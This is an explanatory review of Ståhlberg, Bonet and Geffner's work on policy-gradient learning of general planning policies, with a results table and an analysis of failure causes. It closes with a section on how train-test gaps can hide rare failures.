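In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) aimed to solve nearly 100 percent of new problems and investigated the cause when they fell short. They used planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The program receives an exact description of every object and its relations to the others. They trained on small puzzles and tested mostly on larger ones, which is harder than testing on new puzzles of the same size. Their newest reference dates from 2023, so the results are probably older than the 2025 publication date.

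The table gives results for seven of the ten kinds of puzzle. The policy always took its most probable step, except that it never returned to a state it had already visited.

| Puzzle | Size in training | Size in the test | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 4 to 7 blocks | 8 to 17 blocks | 23 of 23 |
| Moving balls between rooms | 1 to 9 balls | 12 to 50 balls | 20 of 20 |
| Operating a lift | up to 8 floors | up to 59 floors | 30 of 30 |
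| Collecting rewards on a grid | 3 to 10 squares wide | 15 to 25 squares wide | 12 of 15 |
| Fetching keys and opening doors | smaller puzzles | larger puzzles | 11 of 14 |
| Tightening nuts with spanners | up to 4 nuts | up to 12 nuts | 15 of 22 |
| Delivering packages by truck and plane | smaller puzzles | larger puzzles | 8 of 22 |

The policy also solved every test puzzle of the three kinds not shown. These perfect scores are impressive given the difference in size, but each is based on only 20 to 30 puzzles. Even if the 23 block puzzles were a random sample, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 12 percent.

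The rule against revisiting states gives the policy a simple memory, so it offers some evidence on Ghosh and colleagues' argument. When trained with a second algorithm, the policy solved 17 of the 22 delivery puzzles under this rule, but only 3 when it sampled steps at random and could revisit states. Where the team could find the shortest solution, the policy's solutions were on average 77 times as long. The memory let a poor policy keep trying new states until it reached the goal. On the reward-collecting puzzles, however, the policy did better with random sampling, solving 13 of 15, compared with 6 under the memory rule.

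Ståhlberg and colleagues traced the remaining failures to several causes. In the delivery puzzles, their network can't represent whether a vehicle carrying a package is already in the package's destination city, because this involves a relation among three things and the network can represent only simpler ones. More training wouldn't fix this, but when they added the fact to the description of each state, the success rate rose to 91 percent.

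The other obstacle in the delivery puzzles was the training objective. A compact policy can always find some solution, but finding the shortest one is too hard computationally for any compact policy to do for every puzzle. Training that rewards short solutions therefore pushes the policy towards rules that can't work in general. After the team changed the objective to reaching the goal without going round in circles, the policy solved all 22 puzzles.

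In the reward-collecting puzzles, the network had 30 layers and couldn't work out distances of more than 30 steps, so on large grids the nearest reward was sometimes too far away to find. In the spanner puzzles, the network could recognise dead ends, the states from which success is no longer possible, but training seems to have included too few of them. When the team calculated the value of every state exactly instead of learning it from samples, the policy solved every test puzzle.

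They conclude that the limitations have little to do with reinforcement learning itself. The delivery puzzles support this conclusion, since the team fixed them without changing the basic algorithm. However, the spanner puzzles do not support it, because training included too few dead ends, and a shortage of failures to learn from also affects reinforcement learning elsewhere. The team expects the delivery fixes to work on the key-and-door puzzles, which remain unsolved, but has not shown this.

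### Failures that a gap doesn't show

When each episode counts as a success or a failure, the gap has a simple relation to the failure rate:

failure rate on new levels = failure rate on training levels + gap

An agent that fails on 1 percent of both its training levels and new levels has no gap between training and test performance, but it still fails once in 100 episodes. The CoinRun agent that played a new level in every episode had no fixed training set to memorise, so any remaining failures must have had other causes. Wrong moves by a policy that samples its actions, or a reward that penalises failure too lightly, affect familiar and new levels alike.

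Rare kinds of level hardly affect the gap, even when the agent always fails on them. Suppose one level in 10,000 contains a trap that the agent can't handle without practice. A training set of 500 levels has a 95 percent chance of containing no trap, and even a set of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance. The trap adds 0.01 percentage points to the gap. For an agent that succeeds on about 99 percent of new levels, a test of 10,000 episodes measures the success rate with a standard error of 0.1 points, ten times the trap's effect. Training on 10,000 levels can therefore appear to close the gap while the agent still fails at every trap.

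A tester who knows about traps can generate levels that contain them and report the success rate on those levels separately. Korniak and colleagues could see the robot's trouble with wine bottles because they had recorded which object it was trying to lift and reported the success rate for each one. If the robot had instead failed with transparent objects and nobody had recorded transparency, the failures would have been spread over several objects and much harder to recognise.
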